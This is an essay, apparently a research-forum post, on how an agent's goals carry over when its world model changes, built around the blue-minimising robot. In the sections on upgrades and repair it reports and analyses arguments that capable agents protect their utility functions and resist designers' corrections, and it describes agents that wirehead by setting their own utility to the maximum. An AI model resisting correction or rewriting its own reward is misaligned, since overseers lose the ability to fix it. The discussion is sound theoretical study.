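Hibbard wanted agents that don't delude themselves, and he used human motivation as his guide. He couldn't see his dogs as he wrote, but he was confident they were in the kitchen. He couldn't hear them either, so he believed they were resting. He judged that they were reasonably happy from his model of the world, which he had built from observations but which included things he wasn't observing. Hiding the dogs from himself wouldn't help them, so he had no reason to do it.

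His agents compute utility in two steps. From its history *h* of actions and observations, the agent first picks the most probable model *q*, favouring short programs. The model has internal states *z*, which the agent can't observe directly. The utility of the history is then an average over those states:

u(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) · u_q(*h*, *z*).

Suppose a robot of this kind assigns a probability of 0.95 to a crate having blue paint on it, and its utility is −1 if the paint is there and 0 if it isn't. Its expected utility is now −0.95. Capping the camera leaves it at −0.95, because the model predicts that the paint will still be there. If a shot would lower the probability to 0.05, the robot expects a utility of −0.05 and fires.

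The designers have to write u_q before they know what model the agent will learn, so Hibbard proposes that they write specifications, which might be text, pictures, sounds or tables of numbers, and have the agent match them to structures in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. He accepts that this can't work in an environment the designers know nothing about, but he thinks it should work for machines built to act in the physical world. He supports this with two simple examples but no general proof.

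The result of applying Hibbard's method to a blue-minimising robot depends on how the designers specify the target. If they specify "a cell with intrinsic blue colour", nothing in a good model of the room matches, and the robot either searches for ever or has no reason to fire. If they use a hundred photographs of painted crates, both blue paint and blue light match, so it is still unclear whether the hologram counts. "Blue paint" would work, but only because the designers have already decided about holograms. The method suits a robot whose designers know what they want in the room, whereas Wei Dai's robot comes with only a utility function over grids.

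### Diamonds

A goal about diamond seems more precise than one about colour. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes an agent that should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. A carbon atom counts as diamond if it has covalent bonds with four others of its kind.

Even this goal is hard to give to an agent. The designers may not know what carbon is ultimately made of, and even if they know what diamond is, they may not know how to find it inside the agent's model. The second problem is especially serious for AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every program that might predict its sense inputs. The designers know what a program's output means, because it predicts what AIXI's webcam will show. But the program's inner workings could take any form, and there is no general rule for reading an amount of diamond out of them. The designers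 can therefore only give AIXI goals about its inputs. If they ask for pictures of diamonds, it will arrange for pictures of diamonds to be put in front of its webcam.

One might instead fix the representation in advance. Arbital describes a hypothetical agent, AIXI-atomic, which considers only universes made of classical atoms, as in the physics of around 1900. In such a universe, a simple function can measure diamond by counting the carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. But the agent is in our universe, so it eventually sees the results of quantum experiments. It can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allow that. The simplest remaining explanation is that a gigantic computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling the agent's webcam. AIXI-atomic then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer,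 and it is hard to guess what it would do to our universe in the attempt.

A grid robot that could learn, but only about grids, would be in the same position. To explain why the hologram survives every shot, it might suppose that a large arrangement of cells beyond the camera's view works as a machine that repaints the cell. It might then choose its shots for their effect on that hidden machine. This is one way a very rational version of the robot could come to try to influence a grid elsewhere, as a commenter suggested earlier. Wei Dai's robot wouldn't do this, because it never looks for an explanation.

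Common sense suggests that the diamond agent should conclude that carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons all along, and carry on. Arbital calls this "utility rebinding" and reports that nobody has a formula for it. The new definition also raises new questions. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the original goal doesn't determine whether a diamond made of it counts. Arbital compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees, which have some human mental abilities but not others. In the grid robot example, painted crates correspond to ordinary carbon and holograms to carbon-14.

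### Propositions instead of worlds

All of these goals assign values to complete descriptions, whether of a grid, a history or a universe of atoms. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues that an agent doesn't need such descriptions. He criticises a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, an agent's beliefs are about possible physical configurations of the universe, and its preferences are a computable function of those configurations. If the universe is made of quarks, someone who cares about beauty then needs a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks.

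Demski starts instead from what the agent can think about. Tables and quarks then have equal standing, since the agent infers both from experience. He uses a framework that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. The agent assigns a probability P and a desirability D to each proposition it can entertain. Any proposition can be divided into more detailed ones, so the framework never requires a complete description of the world.

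The desirabilities must fit together. If A and B can't both be true, then

D(A or B) = [P(A)D(A) + P(B)D(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

A proposition that covers two cases is worth the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) gives the example of someone who prefers the Museum of Jurassic Technology to the Getty. That person should rank "one or the other" above the Getty and below the Museum of Jurassic Technology.

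This looks promising for a robot that acquires new concepts. When it learns about holograms, it can keep the proposition "cell five is blue" and divide it in two. Suppose that proposition has a desirability of −1, and that cell five's not being blue has a desirability of 0. The robot now learns that a blue cell is a painted surface with probability 0.9 and a hologram with probability 0.1. The averaging rule requires that

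0.9 × D(surface) + 0.1 × D(hologram) = −1.

Many pairs of values satisfy this. The last column shows what each pair implies in a nightclub, where half of all blue cells are holograms.

| D(surface) | D(hologram) | D(blue cell) at first | D(blue cell) in the nightclub |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −10/9 | 0 | −1 | −0.56 |
| −11/9 | 1 | −1 | −0.11 |

A robot with the values in the first row objects to holograms as much as to paint. A robot with the values in the second row is indifferent to holograms, and one with the values in the third row likes them. All three agree about how bad a blue cell is until they can tell paint from light. All three are also coherent, so coherence doesn't decide whether holograms count.

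The example also makes two assumptions that don't follow from the rule. The first is that the robot keeps its old value of −1. The rule only relates desirabilities that the agent has at the same time, so the robot could revise that value while learning about holograms and remain coherent. The second is that "cell five is blue" turned out to mean "there is a surface or a hologram there". If the proposition was about intrinsic colour, the robot has learned that it is false. Jeffrey and Bolker's framework leaves out propositions that the agent is certain are false, so the desirability of intrinsic blue then puts no limit on the desirability of paint. Which of these the robot has learned depends on what a blue cell stood for, and the theories of content give different answers.

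Wei Dai's robot isn't an agent of this kind, because its model has 19,683 complete states and it has no way to divide any of them. A robot built to Demski's design could learn about the projector without crashing, but it would still need a source for its preferences about holograms.

Demski's second reason for avoiding complete worlds is that a utility function defined on them may not be computable. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. No program that reads through an endless record of days can confirm that the button is never pressed, so this utility function isn't computable. But the agent can still assign a probability to pressing the button some day, and revise it as the days pass.

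In a review of Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, doubts that this helps much. Suppose a randomly chosen program is running, and somebody presses the button on day *n* if the program stops after exactly *n* steps. Each day's result is easy to compute, but the probability that the button is *ever* pressed is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. This dispute doesn't affect the grid robot, which has few states and looks only one step ahead.

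Kosoy's other criticism does apply here. She agrees with Demski that goals shouldn't have to be about the microscopic state of the universe, but she thinks his framework only hints at a solution. A full solution would specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and explain how observations change their desirability. The hologram example supports her, because the averaging rule couldn't be applied until somebody redescribed "blue cell" in the robot's new language. She also thinks the framework is unnecessary, because one can keep the utility function and change what it is about.

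### Computations

Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, propose that an agent's values should concern the computations that the physical world carries out. Each of the agent's hypotheses covers both what the physical world is like and what various programs would output. One hypothesis can describe the world with cells and another with quantum fields. A procedure called the bridge transform works out from each hypothesis which programs the world is running. The agent's loss function (like a utility function, except that lower is better) depends only on which programs run and what they output, so it stays defined whatever the physics turns out to be.

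Roughly, the world runs a program if physical events would differ had the program's output been different. Suppose a lamp lights with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 0 and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 1. The two cases share a 0.2 chance of light and a 0.1 chance of darkness, so the probability that the world isn't running the program is at most 0.3. If the lamp were equally likely to light in both cases, the lamp would be no evidence that the program was running. For this test to make sense, the agent has to be uncertain about the output without assigning it a probability. That is why the theory is "infra-Bayesian", meaning it uses sets of probability distributions where ordinary Bayesian theory uses one.

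Kosoy and Appel considered something closer to de Blanc's method, in which each hypothesis would include a map from its physics to the ontology of the agent's values. They rejected it because such maps make strange hypotheses too simple. Once a hypothesis includes a description of what counts as a paperclip, a rule that doubles a constant of physics when all the paperclips are red adds little complexity, so an agent that favours simple hypotheses would have to take that rule seriously. With such a map, the grid robot might hesitate to shoot the last blue cell in case the laws of physics changed.

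Their example closest to the grid robot is an agent that wants gliders in the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by a fixed rule. Gliders are small patterns that travel across the grid. For this agent, a stretch of the game's history is real if the world runs the computation that generates it. For the grid robot, the rule would be that each cell keeps its colour until a shot turns it from blue to grey. By this standard, a laptop running that rule would contain real cells. It is less clear whether a room of painted crates would, because that depends on how the crates are connected to the program's output. The robot's own processor also runs the rule every time it predicts a shot. If those runs count, the robot might be able to achieve its goal by imagining a clean grid.

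The theory handles diamonds in the same way. The designers choose a theory of physics in which diamond has a definition, and the agent checks whether the world runs computations that simulate that theory. Unlike AIXI-atomic, this agent can believe in quantum fields while its goal is about classical atoms. Kosoy and Appel say that different definitions of diamond might agree in our universe but differ in others, and that no single definition is the right one. They leave open how to handle theories of physics that involve chance.

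The drawback of this approach is Kosoy and Appel's monotonicity principle, which says that the agent's loss must never go up when more programs run. They require this because the bridge transform can show that the world runs a program but can never rule one out, since a closer look at the world might always reveal more computation. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, the principle makes death the worst possible outcome. It also means extra copies of the agent can do no harm, because only the best-off copy counts.

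Wei Dai's robot breaks this principle by definition, because it assigns negative value to the existence of blue cells, and an agent that obeys the principle can't assign negative value to the existence of anything. Such an agent judges the world by the best grid in it, so one laptop with an all-grey grid would outweigh any number of blue ones. A world with no grid, and therefore no blue cells, would be as bad as a world whose only grid was entirely blue. So the theory describes a different robot, one that wants a clean grid to exist somewhere.

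People break the principle too, since we can imagine worlds worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel list several possible responses: humans may not be perfect physicalists, the theory may be flawed, agents may never be certain that death is the end, or perhaps we should accept the odd consequences. In a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year later, Kosoy called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and wrote that every solution she knew of required accepting something strange. The original post argues that an AI built this way might still serve people well, because it would go wrong mainly when choosing between the destruction of everything and something even worse. This argument is more reassuring for goals such as making diamonds than for goals such as getting rid of blue.

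### Concepts that carry over

The robot's goal would not need a special form if "blue cell" were certain to have a counterpart in any better model. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem from the last section guarantees a counterpart for a *natural latent*, their term for a variable that fully explains how two observations are related and can be worked out from either one alone. "Blue" is a natural latent in a room of painted crates, and the theorem applies there without changes to Wei Dai's robot. The exact guarantee no longer holds if there are holograms.

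A guarantee may still hold approximately when a variable doesn't quite meet its conditions. Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits of uncertainty, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Their theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias can work out the first batch's majority with an average uncertainty at most twice as large, or about 0.12 bits.

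The same calculation works for the robot, with the camera's reading and the effect of a shot as the two observations. Suppose that half of all patches show bare wall, 49% show blue paint and 1% show a hologram. The two candidates for "blue" are whether the camera reads blue, which includes holograms, and whether a shot would remove the blue, which doesn't. Each candidate is identical to one of the observations, so it fully explains what the two observations have in common, and it can be worked out from the other observation with about 0.07 bits of uncertainty left over. A better model that explains how the observations are related must therefore determine either candidate to within about 0.14 bits.

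So where holograms are rare, "blue light" and "blue paint" both carry over almost perfectly. This ambiguity hardly matters for communication, because two people who used the word "blue" in these two ways would nearly always agree. It matters more for the robot's goal, because the two candidates differ only about holograms, which are the cases in dispute. In a nightclub where 30% of patches are paint and 20% are holograms, the bounds rise to about 1.2 bits and 1 bit. That is more than the total uncertainty about either candidate, so the bounds guarantee nothing about how well either one carries over.

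The choice of observations matters as well. Wentworth and Lorell's example of a variable that can be read off from any part of a thing is a bike's colour, which almost any small patch of a photograph of the bike reveals. If a hologram fills four patches of the robot's image, any one of them likewise reveals its colour. Judged by its patches, a hologram is as good an example of something blue as a crate is. A 2024 post, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, starts from a similar question. The redness of a marker may be a natural latent over the marker's parts, and the redness of a car over the car's parts, but it isn't obvious what makes them the same redness. The post proves a theorem prompted by this question, but leaves open how the theorem would answer it.

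The guarantee also requires that the two models make the same predictions about the observations. Wentworth and Lorell showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that nearly identical predictions are not enough. They describe a communication line that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that de Blanc used, and 50 bits is tiny compared with a million. Yet the first agent has a natural latent that contains the whole message, while the second has one that contains nothing.

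A different way of constructing the variables partly fixes this. The two agents' variables still differ by about a million bits, but the agents come within about 100 bits of agreeing on what each value implies about the line. A commenter questioned whether the original result was a flaw at all, since a short scientific paper can rightly change how its readers think about a whole field. The grid robot may be a similar case. The robot is certain that a shot removes blue, while a better-informed observer knows about projectors. A single look behind the hologram would give the robot very little information, but enough to divide "blue" into two categories.

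*Math for AI safety* calls natural latents "a first answer" to the question of whether models that predict alike must be translatable into each other. It also points to condensation, a newer theory by Sam Eisenstat. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) presents it as a theory of how to choose hidden variables, with goals and methods much like those of natural latents. Condensation builds on information theory, which studies how to encode data efficiently. The agent stores its information in separate pieces rather than in a single code, and a kind of card catalogue records which pieces it needs for each question. Under certain assumptions, two agents that organise the same information well will have matching pieces.

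*Condensation and relevance* points out that both theories assume the agents already share some variables, which might be the readings of scientific instruments. The aim is to show that agents who agree on these variables will also share more abstract concepts. If the grid robot and a better-informed observer agreed on the nine colours in the camera image, their shared concept would probably be blue light. If they also had to agree on what the laser can remove, they would need a concept of blue paint as well. Someone has to choose the shared variables before either theory applies, and for this robot that choice largely determines whether a hologram is blue.

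## Whether the question matters if the robot does not care

All of these approaches require someone to decide whether a hologram counts as blue. In the thread under *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, steven0461 doubted that anyone needs to decide this. They asked Wei Dai who cares what the robot actually wants, since the robot itself certainly doesn't care.

### The argument from indifference

Written out as steps, the reply is:

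1. The grid robot does not care what it actually wants.
2. People do care what they actually want, but that is because they have additional structure that the robot lacks.
3. A rational agent may be indifferent to anything, including its own preferences.
4. So nobody need be troubled if the robot's true preferences are underdetermined.

Step 1 is true, but "does not care" can mean either ranking the options equal or never comparing them. Someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee has compared them and ranked them equal. The grid robot has made no such comparison, because its utility function ranks 19,683 grids by their blue cells, and what a blue cell stands for is not part of any grid. Step 3 is also true, because a utility function can be about anything, so it need not be about itself. But an agent might still have reason to care about its preferences as a means to something else.

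The other steps don't support reading step 4 as a claim that there is no answer to what the robot wants. A chess program doesn't care what it is trying to do either, but it is still trying to win at chess. steven0461 assumes that the robot's preferences are underdetermined, and argues only that this shouldn't bother anyone.

Or it could mean that the question has an answer but the answer doesn't matter. Step 1 shows only that it doesn't matter to the robot. To conclude that it matters to nobody, we would also have to assume that an agent's wants are important only if the agent cares what they are, which seems false. A dog has never wondered what it wants, but when it scratches at the back door, its owner would like to know whether it needs to go out or has smelled a fox.

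The four steps don't establish the more ambitious conclusion that only agents with some way of settling the question have an answer to it. Step 2 suggests this conclusion, since people can think about what they want and the robot can't. But settling the question may just mean finding an answer that already existed, so the robot could have an answer it can't find. steven0461 would need to show that thinking about the question helps to make the answer true.

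So the argument shows only that the robot has no problem, since it goes on choosing among its ten options whether or not anyone works out what they are for.

### Would the robot refuse an upgrade?

Another commenter thought looking for a version of the robot's goal that applies to the real world was pointless, because the robot "won't agree to any such upgrade". This commenter assumed the robot would hold on to its goal, whereas steven0461 pointed out that an agent can be indifferent to its own preferences. Both can be right about the same agent if it protects its preferences only as a means to achieving its goal.

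Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all self-improving AI systems will protect their utility functions in this way. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he explained that the best way for an agent to maximise its utility is to keep maximising that utility and not some other one. An agent that loves books has a reason to keep out an arsonist who would give it the goal of burning them, because it would then destroy what it now loves. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess robot would resist even a change that made it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro allows for a few odd exceptions, such as an agent whose utility function rewards it for storing a different one.

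He also assumes that the agent has some ability to model the future effects of its actions. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out exactly what this assumption has to include. In their model, each action does something in the world and also picks the utility function that the agent will use next. The agent gives an action *a* the value

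Q(*a*) = E[*u* + γV].

Here E is the expected value, *u* is the utility of the next step, V is the value of everything after that, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent, each using a different version of this formula.

| Agent | Which utility function judges the future | How the agent expects to choose later | Attitude to changing its utility function |
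|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Makes no difference | Seeks the change |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | As it does now | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The one it has now | As its changed self would | Avoids the change |

They give the example of an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a program. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that permanently sets its own utility to the maximum. A hedonistic agent types the command. A realistic agent doesn't, because it foresees that its later self would have no reason to win. An ignorant agent doesn't realise that the command would affect its later moves. It values a plan the same with or without the command, so it might type the command by accident. Omohundro's argument therefore works for agents that foresee what a change to themselves would do and judge the result by their present utility function.

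The grid robot is an ignorant agent. Suppose it has an eleventh option, a button that installs a new utility function that applies to rooms and doesn't count holograms. The robot's model doesn't include the robot or its utility function, so the robot expects the button, like the camera switch, to leave the grid unchanged. It ignores the button while it sees blue, but with no blue in view, pressing the button and doing nothing both score 0. If the robot breaks ties by taking the first option on its list, and the button comes before doing nothing, it presses the button and installs the new utility function.

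Hibbard proved that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues point out that this holds for ignorant agents too. A grid robot with Hibbard's rule would never press the button because it would expect no gain from doing so, not because it was defending its goal. As Alexander remarked about putting a lens on his own robot, only an engineer wearing blue would be in danger while replacing the utility function by hand.

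The robot would need to be more capable to refuse the upgrade. Suppose an improved version still thinks the world is a grid, but plans ten steps ahead and can predict how it would behave after an upgrade. A hologram fills cell five. If the robot keeps its goal, it expects to clear the cell with one shot, for a total of −0.1 over the ten steps. If it presses the button, it expects its new self to leave cell five alone, for a total of −10. It refuses, but only because it wrongly believes the shot would work. If it expected its new self to shoot the same cells at the same times, it would not object. Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents allows such changes, since it guarantees only that the agent's later actions will be as good by its original utility function as if it had never changed.

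Suppose somebody corrects the robot's beliefs first and then offers it the new utility function. The old function accepts only grids, so it returns an error for everything in the new model. The robot therefore cannot compare keeping its goal with changing it, so it can neither refuse the upgrade nor agree to it, although it could have refused while its beliefs about the room were still wrong.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality doesn't require goal preservation, even of more capable agents. An agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal when it stops pursuing it. This seems right about what makes an agent irrational, but it doesn't affect Everitt and colleagues' theorem, which is about how an agent built in a certain way will choose.

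According to Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, arguments that nearly all agents will pursue the same means, such as staying switched on, need an account of what it is to *promote* a goal. On one kind of account, roughly, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. Suppose the grid robot's goal really is about intrinsic blue, which nothing in the room has. Then no action changes the chance of success, so keeping the goal does nothing to promote it. A robot that understood this would have no reason to stop anyone from changing its goal.

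The question would still matter even if the robot refused a new utility function for good reasons. The robot's consent affects whether somebody may install the new function, or at least whether they can do it safely, but not whether that function would express the old goal. An engineer could leave the robot as it is, build a second one with an accurate model, and still need to decide how the second robot's utility function should treat holograms.

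### People who have to deal with the robot

Somebody who shares a building with the robot mainly wants to know where it will shoot. To predict this, they need to know its dispositions, meaning what it would do in each situation, including ones it has never been in. For their safety, it doesn't matter whether the robot shoots because it hates paint or because it hates light.

On some theories, wanting is nothing more than this. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *AI Wellbeing*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent that has them predicts its behaviour well, and explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact. The grid robot may fail the second condition, since "it fires at the first blue cell" already predicts every shot. But if somebody changed the robot's parts, attributing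 beliefs and desires to it would work better than that simple rule, because it correctly predicts that the robot would stop firing if it expected its shots to fail.

A repairer has to know what counts as a fault, which depends on the owner's purpose. Shooting at holograms is a fault if the owner wants painted crates destroyed, but perhaps not if the owner runs a light show. The repairer can usually ask the owner. The repairer also needs to know whether the robot is disposed to resist repair. Everitt and colleagues note that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. The grid robot won't resist, for the reasons above.

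The repairer needs to know what the robot itself wants only if the job is to improve the robot's model of the world without changing its goal. That job is unusual and comes up mainly when no owner is around to say what the robot is for.

The grid robot cannot bargain because it has no way to represent an offer. A more intelligent machine with the same concern about blue might make deals, and the other side would then have to know what it would accept. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* gives examples of systems that would trade away even their goals. A very poor system might take payment to start promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated one might accept a change that preserved some of its goals if the alternative was destruction. An agent might also gain by adding a desire for revenge to its utility function and showing this to its rivals. Omohundro credits this exception to goal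 preservation to Carl Shulman. The threat works because the rivals can predict that the agent would retaliate.

A commenter on *To what degree do we have goals*, another LessWrong post from 2011, makes a similar point about people. The commenter argues that it is hopelessly impractical to treat someone as maximising a known utility function. On this view, cooperation requires only that each person visibly follows some way of making decisions that copes with real problems and that others can predict well enough.

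A machine's dispositions are enough for someone to strike a bargain with it, but they may not settle whether that person has kept the bargain. Suppose someone promises the machine that there will be less blue in the room tomorrow if it doesn't fire today. That night they fit it with a lens that makes blue crates read as yellow. The machine is now as quiet as if they had repainted everything, so its behaviour doesn't show which they did. They have kept their promise if it wanted fewer blue readings, but cheated it if it wanted less blue paint. A careful bargainer could avoid the problem by writing "paint" or "readings" into the agreement, provided the machine has both concepts.

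### Someone who wants to do the robot good

On the desire-fulfilment theory of wellbeing, what is good for the robot depends on whether it gets what it wants, so a benefactor needs to know more than the robot's dispositions. In the theory's simplest form, which Heathwood sets out in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, getting what you want is good in itself for you, and not getting it is bad in itself for you. You don't have to feel anything when it happens, or even know about it, because a desire is satisfied whenever what you want is the case, as Lukas explains in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*.

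Two robots could shoot in exactly the same circumstances even though one wants less blue paint and the other wants less blue light on its sensor. In the hologram room, switching off the projector or capping the camera helps only the second. Capping the camera resembles the experience machine, a well-known thought experiment about people. The machine could give you any pleasures you liked, but you could no longer achieve anything you wanted in the real world. Many people judge that life in the machine would be much worse for them. Even though the robot will never ask, whether capping its camera would be a kindness depends on what it wants.

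The theory gives odd results if the robot wants fewer cells with *intrinsic* blue. No cell has intrinsic blue, so the robot already has everything it wants and always will. A robot that wanted as many such cells as possible would be permanently frustrated. Neither robot would notice, and nobody could make either one better off.

It isn't even clear that the contented robot is doing well. Philosophers who work on this theory often distinguish a desire for something from an aversion to its opposite. The robot benefits all the time if it desires a world without blue cells, but it has only escaped harm if it is averse to blue cells. We can't determine which is true from its utility function. Adding 9 to every utility would make a clean grid worth 9 instead of 0 and a completely blue one worth 0 instead of −9, but the robot would take the same shots. The choice of zero therefore doesn't affect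 what the robot does, though it matters a great deal when we judge whether the robot has a good life.

Many desire theorists would consider what the robot would want if it knew more. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the example of someone who wants a slice of cherry pie without knowing they are allergic to cherries. Eating it would satisfy their desire without doing them any good. One remedy is to count only what a fully informed version of the person would advise them to want. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this refinement does not affect whether AI systems can have wellbeing, because any AI with actual desires will also have idealised ones.

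The grid robot looks like a counterexample. On a dispositional theory such as Stalnaker's, it has an actual desire for fewer blue cells. But a fully informed version of it would have a utility function that returns an error. That version could give no advice until somebody translated its goal, and at least two translations fit. After learning about the cherries, the person with the allergy still wants food that is good to eat and can use the new information to choose it, but the robot has no wider aim of this kind.

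All this assumes that it is possible to benefit the robot. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that it is possible to benefit some existing AI systems. Their main case is the language agent, a program that stores its observations, plans and goals as ordinary sentences and uses a language model to decide what to do with them. In one experiment, such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, so it invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that on most theories of desire this agent wanted a party, and that on the desire-fulfilment theory its life went better if it got one. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) is more tentative, and claims only that existing technology can create key properties of systems with wellbeing.

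Someone trying to help an agent in Smallville would face a version of Wei Dai's question. The residents see and act on the town entirely through written descriptions. The sentence in the agent's memory that records its wish for a party doesn't specify whether a simulated party counts. If it does, the agent got its wish, but if the agent wants a party in the ordinary sense, with people in a room, nothing that happens in Smallville can satisfy it.

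Whether the grid robot could have wellbeing depends on which desires count. A purely dispositional theory implies that Radioman, who turns on radios for no reason he can see, is better off every time one comes on. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, therefore holds that only genuine attraction to something matters for wellbeing, and not the mere disposition to pursue it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest one way to apply this to machines, on which an agent is genuinely attracted to an action if it arrived at the action by reasoning towards its basic goals, and not through habit or something like an addiction. The grid robot seems to pass this test, since it chooses by scoring predicted results, and Alexander's robot fails. It is hard to believe that comparing ten numbers determines whether something can be benefited, which suggests that the test is too easy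 to pass.

Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, thinks that the desires that matter for wellbeing involve more than motivation. They also involve a positive emotion or similar state directed at the thing desired, or at least a disposition to have one. If you leave the last slice of pizza because you don't want to be the person who takes it, you do what you are most motivated to do, but you still give something up, because you felt enthusiasm for the pizza and none for good manners. Without this condition, we might have to worry about the welfare of corporations, which arguably have beliefs and aims of their own. "We do not feel sympathy for Samsung," he writes. He doesn't think that the emotion has to be conscious, so his view allows for machines that have wellbeing without experience. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, argues instead that an AI with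 preferences would not be a welfare subject unless it were conscious.

The grid robot has no emotions and, as far as anyone can tell, no experience, so on either view nobody can benefit it. steven0461 would then be right that we have no reason, for the robot's own sake, to find out what it wants. But that is because the robot lacks feelings, not because it never asks the question, since the dog doesn't ask it either.

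### Why Wei Dai raised the case

Wei Dai was concerned with people, not the robot. He used the robot to argue that people's goals don't become much easier to find once we grant that they partly choose by prediction. The grid robot's goal takes up one line of code, and we still can't tell from it whether the robot wants less paint or less light. Nobody has found a comparable line of code in people.

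Although people are more complicated than the grid robot, they could be easier to read, because they also provide more evidence. Someone trying to get rid of blue things who came across a hologram might walk round it, find the projector, and either unplug it or laugh and leave it on. The grid robot could never show us that much. But we would be watching the person learn about holograms and respond, and they may be making up their mind on the spot, as a programmer who had never considered the case might.

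The commenter who called the question moot was hopeful for a different reason. They wrote that people don't have a fixed model of the world and seem to be motivated by pleasure and pain, which no better model can show to be unreal. That would help if people wanted only pleasure and the absence of pain. But people who would refuse the experience machine also want other things, such as real friends or real achievements, and a better model might change what they think friends and achievements are.

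steven0461 didn't claim that goals are easy to read off behaviour, whether a robot's or a person's. With people, they wrote, we aren't limited to watching what they do on autopilot, because we can ask them.

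## How people can defer to a better-informed self

Asking people what they want works only if they know, and a strange enough discovery could leave them without an answer. In their comment, steven0461 wrote that if somebody asked them what they really wanted after "some weird ontology change", they could reply that they had some guesses but didn't really know, and would like to defer to a smarter version of themselves.

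steven0461 thinks of preference extrapolation, the attempt to work out what someone would want with better knowledge and more thought, in the same way. On this view, it puts the question of what you want to some system that you would like to answer it for you. It doesn't look at what your behaviour suggests you are trying to do and then do that better.

### Alfred's puppy

The post *On the limits of idealized values* discusses the idea that what you should value depends on what you would value in better conditions. In one example, Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy, but Doggo is really a simple, non-conscious robot that mischievous aliens built. If Alfred knew that his model of Doggo was so badly wrong, he would stop caring about Doggo in the same way, and he would not need an adviser to tell him to.

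A small change to the story makes it harder. Suppose the aliens gave Doggo some of the processes that make up a puppy's mind, left out others, and joined them together in a way that no animal's brain does. Alfred learns all this and can't tell whether his wish for a happy puppy still applies. To defer, he has to get through four steps:

1. He recognises that his wish may not fit what Doggo turned out to be.
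2. He names an adviser, such as an Alfred who understands alien engineering and has thought about minds for years.
3. The adviser answers.
4. Alfred accepts the answer, and it changes how he treats Doggo.

The grid robot fails at the first step because its model doesn't include its own goal or anything the goal could fail to fit. The second step is easier than it looks, because Alfred can pick out an adviser by description, just as a sick person can ask for the best doctor in town without knowing who that is or what the doctor will prescribe.

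The third step is peculiar because the adviser, a wiser Alfred, doesn't exist. Unless somebody builds a machine that can simulate him, Alfred can only estimate the adviser's answer by studying Doggo and thinking for longer. In the meantime, deferring mostly means avoiding anything Alfred couldn't undo, such as taking Doggo apart.

Studying Alfred's past behaviour would not be a good substitute. *a brief tutorial on preferences in ai*, a LessWrong post about methods for learning what people prefer, mentions two algorithms that treat inconsistent choices as random deviations from an underlying "true" utility function. From Alfred's shopping, such an algorithm might infer that he prefers one brand of dog food and sometimes forgets to buy it. But he did all of that shopping while he believed that Doggo was a puppy, so it is equally consistent with caring about anything that acts like a puppy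 and with caring about anything that has a puppy's mind.

### Caring which desire wins

steven0461 didn't say what the "additional structure" in people is. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described one candidate in 1971. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a summary from a university philosophy department, sets out his definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and the first-order desires that actually move a person to act make up that person's will. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A psychologist who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for drugs, to understand her patients, without wanting the craving to make her take any. If someone also wants the first-order desire to move them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

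A *wanton* has no second-order volitions. Frankfurt compares three addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict wants to be moved by her desire to abstain, but she acts on the craving. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to get it back if it faded. The wanton addict may have conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. In Frankfurt's terms, all nonhuman animals are wantons, and so is the grid robot if it has desires at all. The robot's skill at comparing ten scores doesn't change this, since a wanton can be good at working out how to get what he wants.

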